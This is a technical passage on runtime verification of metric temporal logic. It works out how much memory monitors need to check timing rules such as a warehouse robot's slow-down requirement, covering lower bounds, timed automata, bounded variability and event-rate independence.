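The set is empty before the first sample, and after each update the monitor deletes the marks that lie in the past. For H[a,b] ψ it marks the same range whenever ψ fails, and the output is true when k has no mark. "Since" also has to withdraw marks, because a failure of φ cancels everything that depended on an earlier ψ. The update for φ S[a,b] ψ has four cases, and the output is again true when k ∈ V(k):

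| What holds at sample k | New set V(k) |
|---|---|
| φ and ψ | V(k−1) ∪ [k+a, k+b] |
| ψ only | [k+a, k+b] |
| φ only | V(k−1) |
| neither | empty |

In the second row the old marks go but the new ones stay, since φ only has to hold after the sample at which ψ does. For s S[2,3] p on the same run, this gives:

| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked samples | none | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 4 | 7, 8 | none | none |
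| s S[2,3] p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output matches the bottom row of the previous table. Ulus proves that the output always agrees with the formula's definition. A mark on k can only come from a sample between k − b and k − a at which ψ held, and it remains only if φ has held at every sample after that sample.

All the marks lie between k and k + b, so the set has a bounded size. The memory it takes depends on how the marks are spread out, because the monitor stores them as intervals and merges those that overlap or touch. With a wide window, a ψ that holds at almost every sample produces one long interval. The set takes more memory when the window is narrow and far in the past and ψ keeps switching on and off. For example, if a person is near at every other sample, O[125,125] p produces 63 separate marks that cannot be merged.

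A related monitor by Reinbacher and colleagues lists the stretches during which ψ failed. It drops any stretch too short to fill the whole window, because such a stretch can never make the formula false. For an interval [a,b], the list has at most (2b − a + 2)/(b − a + 2) entries. This limit is two entries for [5,1500], where the shift registers needed 2,999 cells, and 63 entries for [125,125], the same as the worst case for marking.

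Each entry in such a list consists of two clock times, which need more bits as the run goes on. At 50 Hz, a sample number takes 21 bits by the end of an eight-hour shift and 31 bits after a year. Strictly speaking, a monitor that stores them is not trace-length independent, although its memory grows only logarithmically. Reinbacher and colleagues choose registers large enough for the expected mission. A monitor can also avoid this growth by storing distances from the present, which never need to exceed b.

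### The robot rule in 137 bits

With time counted in samples at 50 Hz, the past version of the robot rule is

G(O[125,125] p → O[0,25] H[0,100] s)

The two windows on the right end at the present sample, so all the marks for each window merge into a single interval that starts now, and the monitor only has to track how much of that interval is left. Gunadi and Tiu use the same fact on Android phones. They allow only intervals that begin at zero, so they need just one time-stamp per timed operator. The robot can track the remaining time with a saturating counter, which counts up to a fixed limit and then stays there.

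The counter for H[0,100] s counts consecutive slow samples. It returns to 0 at a fast sample and stops at 101, the number of samples in a window that includes both ends. Its 102 possible values take 7 bits, and H[0,100] s is true when the counter is at 101. The counter for O[0,25] counts the samples since H[0,100] s was last true and stops at 26. Its 27 possible values take 5 bits, and the right-hand side of the rule is true when this counter is at most 25.

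That shortcut doesn't work for O[125,125] p, because at each step the monitor must check whether a person was near exactly 125 samples earlier. It therefore has to store one bit for each of the last 125 samples, which takes a 125-bit shift register. The total is 125 + 7 + 5 = 137 bits.

At each sample, the monitor updates the two counters, reads the oldest bit in the register and then shifts in the new value of p. It raises an alarm if the oldest bit is 1 and the second counter equals 26. The register starts full of zeros. The starting values of the counters make no difference, because the first value of p takes 125 samples to come out of the register, and by then both windows lie entirely within the run.

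In the violating run from the earlier worked example, a person was near from 1.00 to 1.40 s and the robot was slow from 1.30 to 3.34 s. The monitor's state at some of the samples is:

| Time | Person near 2.5 s earlier? | Slow samples in a row | Samples since a full slow window | Rule at this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 s | no | 1 | 26 | holds |
| 3.30 s | no | 101 | 0 | holds |
| 3.36 s | no | 0 | 1 | holds |
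| 3.50 s | yes | 0 | 8 | holds |
| 3.84 s | yes | 0 | 25 | holds |
| 3.86 s | yes | 0 | 26 | violated |

The alarm at 3.86 s concerns the person near at 1.36 s.

The monitor needs 137 bits whether it has run for a minute or a year. That fits in 18 bytes, whereas the full record of p and s over one shift takes 360 kB. The 137 bits include only what the monitor carries from one sample to the next, not the program itself or the scratch space for the current calculation. A monitor that must also store whether it has ever raised an alarm needs one more bit.

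Most of the saving over the other methods comes from the counters:

| Part of the rule | Window of past values | Shifted intervals | Register and counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| O[125,125] p | 125 bits | 126 bits | 125 bits |
| H[0,100] s | 100 bits | 101 bits | 7 bits |
| O[0,25] of the row above | 25 bits | 26 bits | 5 bits |
| Total | 250 bits | 253 bits | 137 bits |

The monitor needs 137 bits when it is built directly from the formula, one operator at a time. This is not a proven minimum, and some of the bits are unnecessary. Once the robot has moved slowly for two seconds, it has met the requirement for every sample from 2 to 2.5 seconds earlier in which a person was near. The register still holds the bits for those samples, although they can no longer affect any verdict.

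The same parts work for a window that lies entirely in the past. O[a,b] φ is equivalent to O[0,b−a] O[a,a] φ, so a register of a bits followed by a counter is enough. The short past rule from the previous section, G(O[0.5,2] p → s), becomes G(O[25,100] p → s) in samples. It needs a 25-bit register and a 7-bit counter, 32 bits in all. In this construction, the register grows by one bit for each sample between the present and the near end of the window, while extending the far end adds only a few bits to the counter.

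### Future operators on an unfinished run

A specification writer may prefer to keep the original rule, which uses "eventually" and "always". Thati and Roşu also have a procedure for future operators, which rewrites the formula after each observation into what remains to be checked. Suppose the monitor is checking F[0,25] G[0,100] s for a sample with a person near. After a fast sample, F[0,24] G[0,100] s remains. After a slow sample, there are two ways to succeed, so the remaining formula is "G[0,99] s or F[0,24] G[0,100] s".

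The remaining formula can become a complicated combination of shifted versions. Thati and Roşu store it in a table with one bit for every subset of the m versions and propositions, and their memory bound is proportional to m·2^m. For the robot rule, m is about 130, so a single table would have around 10^39 bits. A program that stored only the combinations that occur would need far less. By contrast, the memory for past formulas is proportional to m.

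Their definition of truth also causes trouble if the monitor has to give verdicts during the run. It applies to finite traces and counts any "until" still waiting at the last observation as false. Basin, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring*, object that this evaluates future operators on a truncated trace. The monitor reports a violation even if the "until" would come true at the next observation.

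On the robot rule, a monitor that evaluates the rule at each sample as though the run ended there can report both violation and satisfaction too early. If a person comes near at 1.00 s and the robot slows down at 1.30 s, within the permitted half second, the monitor reports a violation from 1.00 to 1.28 s because the run so far contains no slow sample. At 1.30 s it reports that the rule holds, because a single slow sample with nothing after it counts as "slow for the next two seconds".

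The procedure carries unfinished requirements forward and treats them as false only at the end of the trace. It is therefore sound for checking a recorded run against the finite-trace definition. The objection applies to using it for a verdict at every moment of an ongoing run. Formulas with only past operators inside an outer "always" do not have this problem.

### Waiting for the horizon

Monitors usually get correct results for bounded future operators by delaying the verdicts. Basin and colleagues describe monitors that queue observations and evaluate a formula at a given moment only when enough time has passed to settle it. For the robot rule the horizon is 2.5 seconds, so 125 earlier samples are waiting at any time. A queue that stores both p and s for each sample takes 250 bits.

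The monitor can do better by delaying only what it has to. It can evaluate p at sample i immediately. It can determine whether G[0,100] s held at i after reading sample i + 100, because the answer equals the value of H[0,100] s at that later sample, which the 7-bit counter supplies. Settling F[0,25] takes up to 25 more samples, and the 5-bit counter handles this step. The arrow in the rule combines two values that belong to the same sample but become available 125 samples apart, so the shift register has to hold p until both are available. This is the same monitor as before, and 125 of its 137 bits store values of p during this delay.

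The memory for other formulas can be counted the same way. When an operator such as ∧ or → joins two parts with different horizons, the monitor stores the results of the part it can evaluate first, using one bit for each sample of the difference between the horizons. A general φ U[0,b] ψ takes about one bit per waiting sample, plus a counter for how many consecutive samples φ has held. When ψ holds, the monitor sets the bit of every waiting sample since which φ has held continuously. After a sample has waited b steps, its bit is the verdict. For an "until" with no upper limit, waiting does not guarantee a verdict.

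Waiting keeps the memory independent of the length of the run, but the queue has to hold everything that arrives during the wait. At 100 Hz, the robot's register would need 250 bits instead of 125, while each counter would need only one more bit. Basin and colleagues make memory depend less on how fast data arrives by using a monitor that can also report that two undecided verdicts will be equal.

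## When must a monitor's memory grow without limit?

The warehouse monitor spends 125 of its 137 bits on a shift register, which records the samples at which a person was near. Some rules make a record of this kind unavoidable, however clever the monitor. The simplest are punctual rules of the form "every p is followed by q exactly d seconds later":

G(p → F[d,d] q)

In the warehouse, p could again mean that a person is within 1.5 m, and q could mean that a warning lamp is on. With d = 2.5, the lamp must be on exactly 2.5 seconds after every sample in which a person is within 1.5 m.

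### One bit for every sample

At r samples per second, d seconds contain n = r × d samples. A monitor with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, and its later verdicts depend only on its present state and the samples still to come. If two runs leave it in the same state and then continue in the same way, it must give them the same verdicts. This leads to a lower bound on M:

1. Consider all runs of n samples in which the lamp stays off. At each sample a person is near or not, so there are 2^n different patterns of p. None of these runs has broken the rule yet, because the first deadline falls on sample n + 1.
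2. Pick any two different patterns, u and v. At some sample i, one of them (say u) has a person near and the other does not.
3. Continue both runs identically. For the next n samples nobody is near, and the lamp is on at every sample except i + n. After that, nobody comes near again.
4. The run that began with u violates the rule, because the person near at sample i got no light at i + n. The run that began with v satisfies it, because every person in v was near at some other sample j, and the lamp was on at j + n.
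5. The monitor must tell these two runs apart, so u and v must leave it in different states. This holds for every pair of patterns, so 2^M ≥ 2^n and M ≥ r × d.

At 50 Hz and d = 2.5, the bound is 125 bits. A shift register uses the same amount, so it is optimal for this rule. The bound rises to 2,500 bits at 1,000 Hz and to 2.5 million bits, or about 312 kB, at 1 MHz. None of these figures depends on how long the robot has been running.

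Dense time sets no upper limit on the sampling rate, so any number of observations can fall within d seconds. The argument works for each number, so a monitor with M bits fails on some run with M + 1 observations in the first d seconds. The memory therefore has to grow without limit even if runs last no longer than 2d seconds.

In dense time, a single real-valued time-stamp can have infinitely many digits, so theorists usually measure memory in clocks instead of bits. Each clock, as in a timed automaton, holds one real number. The punctual rule still needs unbounded memory by this measure, because the monitor needs a separate clock for each person still waiting for a light. Ho and colleagues give a closely related example. A timed automaton with one clock can recognise runs in which some event *a* has no event exactly one time unit after it, by guessing which *a* to time. But no timed automaton,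 with any number of clocks, can recognise the opposite property, that every *a* has an event exactly one time unit after it.

A real computer's clock has a smallest tick, so the dense-time result never strictly applies. But if the clock counts microseconds and events can arrive at every tick, the bound for d = 2.5 is still 2.5 million bits.

### Rules that need only a few clocks

Relaxing "exactly" to "within" removes the problem. The rule G(p → F[0,d] q) allows the lamp to come on at any time up to d seconds after a person is near. The monitor starts a clock when a person is near and the lamp is off. It ignores anyone else who comes near while the clock is running, since their deadlines are later. When the lamp comes on, it satisfies the rule for everyone waiting, and the clock stops. If the clock passes d, the run has violated the rule. One clock is enough at any event rate. At 50 Hz with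 d = 2.5, it has 126 possible readings and an idle state, which fit in 7 bits instead of 125.

Past operators also escape if their windows have some width. For O[a,b] p, the marking method from the previous section stores the future intervals in which the formula will be true. Each interval is at least b − a long, overlapping ones merge, and none reaches more than b seconds ahead. If there are m separate intervals, the first may be partly over, but the other m − 1 must fit completely, with gaps between them. So (m − 1)(b − a) is less than b, which gives

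m < b/(b − a) + 1

The monitor needs two clocks per interval, one for the person who began it and one for the last person who extended it.

| Window | Value of b/(b − a) + 1 | Most separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| O[0,2] | 2 | 1 |
| O[0.5,2] | 2.33 | 2 |
| O[2,2.5] | 6 | 5 |
| O[2.4,2.5] | 26 | 25 |
| O[2.5,2.5] | infinite | no limit |

Maler, Nickovic and Pnueli (2005), in *Real Time Temporal Logic*, prove a general version of this for signals. Every formula built from past operators with windows of positive, finite length has a deterministic timed automaton, which has exactly one run for each input, so a monitor can follow it. Their automaton for O[a,b] φ starts one clock when φ becomes true and another when φ becomes false. It discards the oldest pair once the second clock passes b. If φ becomes true again after a gap shorter than b − a, the automaton ignores the gap, because the resulting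 intervals in which O[a,b] φ holds overlap. For "since", the automaton has an extra state for when the left-hand side fails, and it erases every clock when it enters that state. The automata for larger formulas run alongside those for their parts.

The paper gives the maximum number of clock pairs as b/(b − a) − 1, which is too low. For O[0,2] p this formula gives no clocks, although the monitor must track how long ago a person was near. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because the printed count and the correct one are both finite when a is less than b, and both grow without limit as the window narrows to a point.

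### A future rule that no fixed number of clocks can handle

It would be natural to expect the same result for future operators, but Maler and colleagues give a formula with a wide window and no deterministic timed automaton:

G[0,a](p → F[a,b] q)

With a = 1 and b = 3, the rule applies only to people who are near during the first second. Whenever one of them is near, the lamp must be on at some moment between 1 and 3 seconds later.

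The proof resembles the one for punctual rules. Suppose two signals, u and v, have different patterns of p during the first a seconds. Let t be the first moment at which they differ, and suppose that a person is near from t to t + ε in u but not in v. In both cases, suppose the lamp is on from time a to a + b, except between t + a and t + b + ε. In u, the person near at t needs a light between t + a and t + b and gets none. In v, anyone near before t gets a light just before t + a, and anyone near after t + ε gets one just after t + b + ε. The monitor must therefore distinguish u from v. Since p can change any number of times during the first a seconds, no fixed number of clocks can record every pattern.

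The same argument works for samples. To check G(p → F[a,b] q) at r samples per second, a monitor needs at least r × a bits, however large b is. The memory requirement therefore comes from the delay before the window opens. The punctual rule is the special case where a = b.

Past formulas avoid this problem because short episodes can't affect them. Maler and colleagues compare the future formula with one that looks back from q, essentially G(¬q → O[a,b] ¬p). This formula allows the lamp to be off only if nobody was near at some moment between a and b seconds ago, so the lamp must be on if a person was near throughout that window. A visit shorter than b − a can't fill the window, so the monitor can discard it. In the future formula, every instant with a person near adds a separate requirement. When a equals b, the two formulas mean the same thing except at the ends of the run, and the monitor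 can't discard any visits under either one.

This suggests a repair, which Maler and colleagues also propose:

G[0,a](G[0,b−a] p → F[a,b] q)

The specification now requires a light only when a person stays near for b − a seconds, and there is again a deterministic automaton for it. In the example, b − a is two seconds, so the lamp may stay off for somebody who walks past in one second. A safety engineer would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

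The original future formula does have a non-deterministic timed automaton. *MITL Model Checking via Generalized Timed Automata and a New Liveness Algorithm* (2024) describes how such automata handle future operators by guessing that an event will happen and checking the guess later. This works well for model checking, where a tool searches through all the guesses, but a monitor has to follow every guess at once. Maler and colleagues point out that it can do this on any particular signal, because only finitely many changes occur in a finite time. The number of guesses it must track still depends on the number of changes, so its memory remains unbounded.

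### The robot rule escapes

The original robot rule, G(p → F[0,0.5] G[0,2] s), has a window that opens immediately, and a monitor can check it with six clocks if it treats the run as a signal and only has to report the first violation. The past version of the rule also seems to need unlimited memory in dense time because it contains "exactly 2.5 seconds ago", but rewriting the rule introduced that delay.

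One clock measures how long the robot has been slow. Until it reaches two seconds, the monitor keeps a second clock, which measures the time since the arrival of the earliest person for whom the robot has not yet completed a suitable slow stretch. That person's half second runs out first, so the run has violated the rule if the robot is fast when the second clock reads 0.5 or more. Later arrivals can share the next slow stretch, so they need no clocks for this check.

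Once the robot has been slow for two seconds, everyone who was near at least two seconds ago has had a full slow stretch. If the robot now becomes fast, it violates the specification exactly when a person was near between 0.5 and 2 seconds earlier. This condition is O[0.5,2] p, which takes four clocks to monitor. If the condition is false, the first person near in the last half second, if there was one, becomes the new oldest unanswered person. The monitor already has a clock for this person, because they began a new marked interval.

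At 50 Hz each clock takes at most 7 bits, for a total of at most 42. The earlier monitor used 137 bits because it also reports on every sample exactly 2.5 seconds later and continues after a violation. If the robot never slows down, those reports reproduce the pattern of p after a delay of 125 samples, which requires at least 125 bits by the argument above.

| Rule | Bits at 50 Hz | Bits at 1,000 Hz | Clocks in dense time |
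|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on within 2.5 s | 7 are enough | 12 are enough | 1 |
| Lamp on exactly 2.5 s later | at least 125 | at least 2,500 | no fixed number |
| Lamp on between 1 and 3 s later | at least 50 | at least 1,000 | no fixed number |
| Robot rule, first violation only | 42 are enough | 72 are enough | 6 |

Finding such a monitor requires thinking about the particular rule. A general procedure for all of MTL must also handle punctual rules, so it needs an assumption about the input.

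### Limiting the number of events

Monitoring methods usually assume bounded variability, a limit k on how many events can occur in any unit of time. Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell note in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2014) that trace-length independence requires such a limit and that physical systems always meet one in practice. For the robot, k is 50 per second. A one-second interval can contain at most 50 samples if it excludes both endpoints and 51 if it includes them, so the exact definition slightly affects how much memory to allocate.

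The limit has to come from knowledge of the sensors, because the specification is not enough to determine it in general. Some formulas do allow only slowly changing runs. Furia and Spoletini (2013), in *Bounded Variability of Metric Temporal Logic*, give the example of a formula describing a square wave with a period of 10 time units, which can have at most three transitions in any 10 units. But they prove that no algorithm can decide, for every MTL formula in dense time, whether it guarantees such a limit. In their discrete-time model, every run has such a limit because at most one event occurs per time unit.

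Setting the limit k too low is dangerous. A camera that reports only changes may normally send five events a second, but a person standing almost exactly 1.5 m away could make p flicker at every frame. A monitor that has reserved space for only five events a second will then have to drop events or stop giving reliable verdicts. For such a sensor, the safe value of k is the highest rate the hardware can produce.

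Bounded variability makes deterministic automata possible again. Nickovic and Piterman, in *From MTL to deterministic timed automata* (2010), build them for MTL with future operators only. They call an earlier, more general method impractical because its automata would be triply exponential in size and use a doubly exponential number of clocks. Ho and colleagues avoid timed automata and present the first trace-length independent procedure for all of MTL in dense time.

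### Separating bounded from unbounded operators

The procedure first rewrites the formula so that no operator without an upper time limit lies inside one that has a limit. The result has the form

Φ(ψ1, …, ψm)

where each ψ is a bounded formula, which depends only on events within a fixed distance, and Φ is an ordinary temporal formula without any time intervals that connects them. The robot rule already has this form. Its only bounded part is p → F[0,0.5] G[0,2] s, and Φ is "always".

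Ho and colleagues illustrate the rewriting with a rule for a gearbox: after every gear change, an injection of fuel must follow in less than 30 seconds, and by then an injection of lubricant must have taken place at some time. Writing c for the gear change, f for fuel and l for lubricant, and letting operators skip the present moment, as theirs do, this is

G(c → F(0,30)(f ∧ O l))

The operator O l has no time limit but lies inside one with a limit of 30 seconds. To evaluate the inner part, a monitor might need to look back to the beginning of the run. The rewritten rule is

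G(c → F(0,30)(f ∧ O(0,30) l) ∨ (F(0,30) f ∧ O l))

If the lubricant came at or after the gear change, it came less than 30 seconds before the fuel, so a bounded "once" is enough. If it came before the gear change, the monitor can evaluate the unbounded "once" at the moment of the gear change, outside the bounded operator, and store the result in a single bit.

Other rules work in a similar way. For "historically", for example:

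F(a,b)(H φ ∧ χ) is equivalent to F(a,b)(H(0,b) φ ∧ χ) ∧ H φ

If φ has always held before some moment less than b seconds ahead, then it held for the b seconds before that moment and at every event before the present one. These two conditions together cover everything before that moment. Unbounded future operators need longer rules. To move an "always" out of a window of length b, the rewriting checks the first 2b seconds inside the window and adds an outer "always" for the rest. The outer part must account for gaps between events, since on the event reading a formula has a value only at events.

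The procedure applies these rules to the most deeply nested cases first and repeats until none is left. In the worst case the formula can grow at a non-elementary rate, that is, faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Ho and colleagues report that this doesn't seem to happen in practice, and that the rewritten formula is often about as long as the original. The rewriting is done before the robot starts, but a longer formula makes the monitor larger and slower for the whole run. A team can avoid the risk by writing its rules in separated form from the start, because every MTL formula has an equivalent in that form.

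### A sliding table and two automata

The monitor assigns each bounded part ψ a new proposition Q and computes the values of Q with a table. The table has one column per recent event, one row for the time-stamps, and one row for each subformula of the bounded parts. If the bounded parts reach at most P time units into the past and F into the future, both rounded up to whole units, then k × P + 1 + k × F columns are always enough.

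Take the rule "whenever p holds, q must hold within 2 seconds", and suppose that events arrive irregularly but never more than two in a second. The table needs 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 columns. After an event at 3.0 seconds, it might look like this:

| Time-stamp | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F[0,2] q | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |
| Q, or p → F[0,2] q | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |

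The q at 1.1 determines the values in the first three columns. The column for 1.9 is still undecided, because q could still occur by 3.9. Suppose the next event arrives at 4.2 and q is false again. The monitor drops the oldest column to make room and, because the 3.9 limit has passed, enters 0 for the event at 1.9 in both lower rows.

A simple version of the procedure would recompute the whole table at every event. The faster version fills in each entry only once, from left to right. It can fill in an entry for φ U(a,b) ψ once the time limit has passed, φ has failed, or a suitable ψ has arrived with φ true until then. The monitor keeps a pointer to the first unknown entry in each row, so it never has to search for that entry.

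Two finite automata then read the values of Q to check Φ. One accepts when the values so far confirm Φ and the other when they refute it, so the verdict is final once either accepts. Neither has clocks, because all the timing is in the table. For a rule of the form "always Q", the confirming automaton never accepts, and the refuting automaton accepts as soon as it reads a 0, which in the example happens after the event at 4.2.

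Ho and colleagues give the cost in a theorem, which also covers an extension of MTL with more general versions of "until" and "since". Let |φ| be the number of subformulas of the rewritten formula and c the sum of the constants in its intervals. Then the monitor needs:

- a table with a number of entries proportional to at most k × c × |φ|
- two automata with at most 2^(2^O(|Φ|)) states each
- time proportional to |φ| per event, on average over the run

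None of these quantities depends on the length of the run. The theorem assumes that a time-stamp fits in a fixed amount of space, although the number of digits in a time-stamp grows slowly as the run gets longer.

The factor k × c corresponds to the lower bound r × d, so for a punctual rule the table is close to the smallest possible, apart from the space for time-stamps and a factor for the size of the formula. For "q within d" it wastes memory, because it keeps a column for every event in the last d seconds when one clock would be enough. The robot rule reaches 2.5 seconds into the future, which rounds up to 3, so its table has 50 × 3 + 1 = 151 columns. Five rows of truth values take 755 bits, and a row of 32-bit time-stamps takes another 4,832. The total is about 700 bytes, roughly 40 times the size of the 137-bit monitor. However, the table works with irregular events, and a team doesn't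 have to design it by hand.

The memory that changes during the run is smaller than the doubly exponential bound. Storing an automaton's current state takes a number of bits singly exponential in |Φ|. The list of transitions can be doubly exponential in |Φ|, but it stays fixed throughout the run.

The time bound is also an average. If many entries are waiting, one event can settle them all at once, and the monitor must then do much more work than usual before the next sample. On a robot with 20 milliseconds per sample, an engineer should check that the monitor can handle the worst case, filling the entire table, within that time.

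The procedure saves memory, but it reports only informative prefixes, so it misses some violations, as in the earlier example of the horn. The rewriting causes no further misses, since Ho and colleagues prove that the original and rewritten formulas have the same informative prefixes. It also cannot repair a badly written rule. They point to Safety-MTL, a fragment in which every "until" has an upper limit once all negations apply directly to propositions. In this fragment, which includes the robot rule, every bad prefix eventually grows into an informative one, so the procedure may report a violation late but never misses one.

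### Remembering every object

Limits on events and time intervals do not help with rules that mention individual objects. Consider "the robot never picks up the same parcel twice", where each parcel has a number. Suppose the robot has collected different sets of parcels in two runs, with parcel x in the first set but not the second. If it now picks up x, it violates the rule in the first run but not in the second. The monitor must therefore distinguish every possible set of parcels.

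If the warehouse has N parcel numbers, there are 2^N possible sets of them, so the monitor needs at least N bits. For a million parcels this is 125 kB. That amount is fixed, but if new numbers keep being added, the memory must grow for as long as the robot works. This holds whether time is discrete or dense, and however slowly the robot collects its parcels. After 1,000 pickups from a stock of a million, identifying the set already takes about 11,400 bits.

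Rules of this kind need first-order temporal logic, which adds variables for objects and quantifiers such as "for every x". Bauer and colleagues developed a version for monitoring Android apps, in which a quantifier ranges only over objects in the current event. One of their rules lets an app send text messages only to numbers in the user's contacts. The monitor doesn't need to remember earlier messages to check this rule, because it can look up each number when the message goes out. So quantifiers alone don't make memory grow. Memory grows when a rule refers to an object again later and there is no limit on how many objects may be waiting for that later reference.

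Their experiments distinguish growth caused by the monitor from growth caused by the formula it checks. They compared their monitor, which starts a submonitor for each relevant object, with an older one that rewrites the formula after every event, using five random traces of 100 events for each formula. On one formula, the older monitor grew steadily because it kept adding copies of the same requirement, while the new one stayed roughly the same size. On another, both tended to grow because the formula required them to keep each object until a later condition held for it. If two objects appear in one event and three more in the next, the monitor has to store all five, and it can never discard them if the condition never holds.

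A time limit in the rule can keep the monitor's memory bounded. If the rule forbids picking up the same parcel twice within ten minutes, the monitor can delete each parcel's number after ten minutes. A robot that collects at most 12 parcels a minute then needs space for about 120 numbers. But bounded memory also requires a limit on the number of objects per event, which bounded variability doesn't provide. A camera that sends 50 frames a second satisfies bounded variability with k = 50 even if each frame lists hundreds of people.

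When a rule doesn't force the monitor's memory to grow, Bauer and colleagues show that the size of their monitor is at most proportional to |σ|^D × 2^C, however long the run. Here |σ| is the size of the current event, D is how deeply the quantifiers are nested, and C is the number of subformulas and their negations, counting each quantified part as a single unit. With two nested quantifiers, 30 people in a frame could produce about 900 submonitors.

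The monitor must also be incomplete. Bauer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every formula in their logic, whether a finite run is a bad prefix. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable problem about matching strings. A formula can encode it because the logic allows any computable relation between objects. Their monitor is sound, so its verdicts are correct, but it misses some violations that are already certain. They left open whether an algorithm can decide in advance which formulas force memory to grow. A short argument is enough to decide this for the parcel rule, but a team with a long first-order specification may have no general test.

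## Does memory depend on how fast events arrive?

Many of the monitors described so far need more memory when events arrive faster, even if their memory stays constant during a run. Doubling the robot's sampling rate doubles the length of its shift register, and the table that Ho and colleagues use grows in proportion to the limit k on events per unit of time. This hardly matters at 50 Hz, but it matters more for a monitor that reads the messages between a robot's software components, which can jump from hundreds to many thousands a second when something goes wrong. Basin and colleagues point out that a monitor's output may be especially valuable during a surge of events, which is also when such a monitor can run out of memory. They describe a monitor that avoids the problem by changing what it reports.

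### Two kinds of independence

Basin and colleagues use whole-number time-stamps. A stream is an infinite sequence of events, in which event i has the time-stamp τ(i). The time-stamps never decrease and eventually pass every number, but several events in a row may share one. The event rate at a time-stamp is the number of events that share it:

er(τ) = the number of events i with τ(i) = τ

If time-stamps count whole seconds, the warehouse robot has an event rate of 50. For any set S of streams, a monitor is

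- trace-length independent on S if, on every stream in S, the memory it needs after event i is constant with respect to i;
- event-rate independent on S if, on every stream in S, this memory is constant with respect to er(τ) for every time-stamp τ up to τ(i);
- almost event-rate independent on S if this memory is at most proportional to the logarithm of the highest event rate so far.

*Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, an earlier paper by Basin, Bhatt and Traytel, measured the memory needed to output the verdict on event i. The newer wording also covers the memory used before the monitor reaches that verdict.

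Every event-rate independent monitor is also trace-length independent, but only if event-rate independence means that one fixed amount of memory is enough for every sequence of event rates, however long. Under a looser definition, a monitor that stored one bit for each second of the run would also qualify, because its memory would not depend on the number of events in a second, even though it would grow with the length of the run.

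Whether the converse holds depends on the set of streams S. Basin and colleagues give a stream in which each time-stamp τ occurs 2^τ times, starting from τ = 0. At event i, the current event rate is between i/2 + 1 and i + 1. Memory that grows with the event rate therefore also grows with the length of this stream, so the two properties are equivalent when S contains all streams.

Under bounded variability, there is a limit on how many events can occur per unit of time. A monitor that queues events until the horizon has passed is then trace-length independent, but it still needs more memory when events arrive faster.

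### Why reporting in order costs memory

Future operators can leave several obligations open at once, according to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026). Tracking these obligations can take little memory if the monitor only has to raise the first alarm. For example, a single clock is enough for "the lamp comes on within d seconds". The monitor needs more memory when it must give a verdict on every event, in the order the events occurred.

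Suppose time-stamps count whole seconds and the monitor evaluates p → F[0,2] q at every sample. The formula says that if a person is near (p), the lamp must be on (q) at that sample or a later one whose time-stamp is at most 2 higher. At the first sample, a person is near and the lamp is off, so the monitor has to wait. Any later sample with nobody near satisfies the formula immediately, but the monitor cannot report this until it has settled the first sample. Until then, it must store whether the formula is already true or still undecided at each sample. If the lamp stays off, the verdict will be false at exactly the samples where a person was near, so each pattern of samples needs its own memory state. Samples with three different time-stamps can be waiting at once, which takes about 150 bits at 50 Hz and 3,000 bits at 1,000 Hz.

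Basin and colleagues say that every in-order monitor that handles future operators has this linear growth. In *Multi-Head Monitoring of Metric Dynamic Logic*, Raszyk, Basin and Traytel identify an exception. For a plain φ U ψ, all undecided events with the same time-stamp eventually get the same verdict, so the monitor needs only a count for each time-stamp. The growth returns with formulas such as "φ now, and ψ at some later event with the same time-stamp", where the verdict on each undecided event also depends on whether φ held at that event.

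Dropping the requirement to report in order does not by itself reduce the memory needed. The monitor could then immediately report the samples with nobody near, but it would still have to store which other samples were waiting for a verdict.

### Expressions in place of verdicts

Basin and colleagues' monitor can also report that two events will have the same verdict before it has determined that verdict. They call this report an equivalence verdict. The idea comes from a way of running an automaton from every position in a word at once, using a single copy of the automaton with one marker for each starting position. Once two markers reach the same state, they move together, so only one needs to be tracked.

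The monitor doesn't build an automaton. It uses Boolean expressions, and two undecided events are in the same situation when their expressions are logically equivalent. The expressions come from the interval-shifting rule for "since", applied forwards in time. Let δ be the gap between event i and the next event. Then φ U[a,b] ψ holds at i in either of two cases:

- a = 0 and ψ holds at i.
- δ ≤ b, φ holds at i, and φ U ψ with the interval [a,b] − δ holds at event i + 1.

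The last condition concerns an event that the monitor has not processed yet, so a variable stands for its value. The procedure for each event is:

1. Compute an expression for every subformula and every shifted version of it, starting with the smallest. The variables in these expressions stand for values at the next event.
2. Go through the list of undecided earlier events. Their variables refer to the present event, so replace each one with the expression just computed. All variables now refer to the next event.
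3. Add the present event to the list, with the expression for the whole formula.
4. Report every event whose expression has become true or false, and delete it from the list.
5. Compare the remaining expressions. If two are equivalent, report that the later event will have the same verdict as the earlier one, and delete the later event.

Basin and colleagues illustrate this with the formula a U[0,1] b on a stream of five events. X1 is the value of a U[0,1] b at the next event, and X0 is the value at that same event of a U[0,0] b, the formula that remains after one unit of time has passed.

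| Event | Time-stamp | True | Gap to next event | a U[0,0] b | a U[0,1] b | Undecided events kept | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | a | 1 | false | X0 | event 0: X0 | none |
| 1 | 2 | a | 0 | X0 | X1 | event 0: X0; event 1: X1 | none |
| 2 | 2 | a | 1 | false | X0 | event 1: X0 | event 0 is false; event 2 equals event 1 |
| 3 | 3 | b | 1 | true | true | none | events 1 and 3 are true |
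| 4 | 4 | a, b | not needed | true | true | none | event 4 is true |

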